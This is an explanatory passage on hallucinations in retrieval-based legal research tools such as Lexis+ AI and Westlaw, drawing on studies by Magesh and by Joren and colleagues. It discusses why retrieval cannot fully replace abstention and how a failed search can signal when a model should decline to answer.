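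Citations make it possible, though not easy, to find these errors. A search for an invented case's name will show that it doesn't exist, but catching a misstated holding from a real case requires reading the opinion. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider such misstatements potentially more dangerous. They also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system removed citations to cases marked as bad law after writing the answer, which would remove the citation where a lawyer most needed it.

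### Whether retrieval can replace abstention

Retrieval reduces the number of questions on which a model needs to abstain, but not to zero, because some facts are not recorded anywhere. If nobody wrote down what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, every document a search returns will be insufficient or false. The model then can't identify the true lunch any better than it could without the search, and the lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate stays the same.

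When there is nothing to find, a legal research tool can cite a real case and still give a false answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name Luther, which was the plaintiff's surname.

The same tools were fairly good at correcting false premises about the law. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that the action must be intentional and cited cases that supported this. In that example, the database contained documents that contradicted the user. But no court opinion states that Judge Wilgarten never existed, so the system had to infer this from the lack of a good match.

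Better retrieval makes a failed search a better reason to abstain. Suppose half of the birthdays that users ask about are on record, and a search finds 90% of those. When it finds nothing, there is only about a 9% chance that a record exists. If the search finds only half of the recorded birthdays, that chance rises to 33%. But a search engine usually returns the closest matches it has, so the system needs another step, such as a sufficiency check, to recognise that the search has failed.

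The results of Joren and colleagues probably understate the value of abstaining on unrecorded facts. Their questions all had known answers, so models could get 35% or more right from memory or partial evidence, and always abstaining when the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. A model can't remember a birthday that nobody recorded, so declining every such question would lose almost no correct answers. But the system would first have to distinguish an unrecorded birthday from one that its search had missed.
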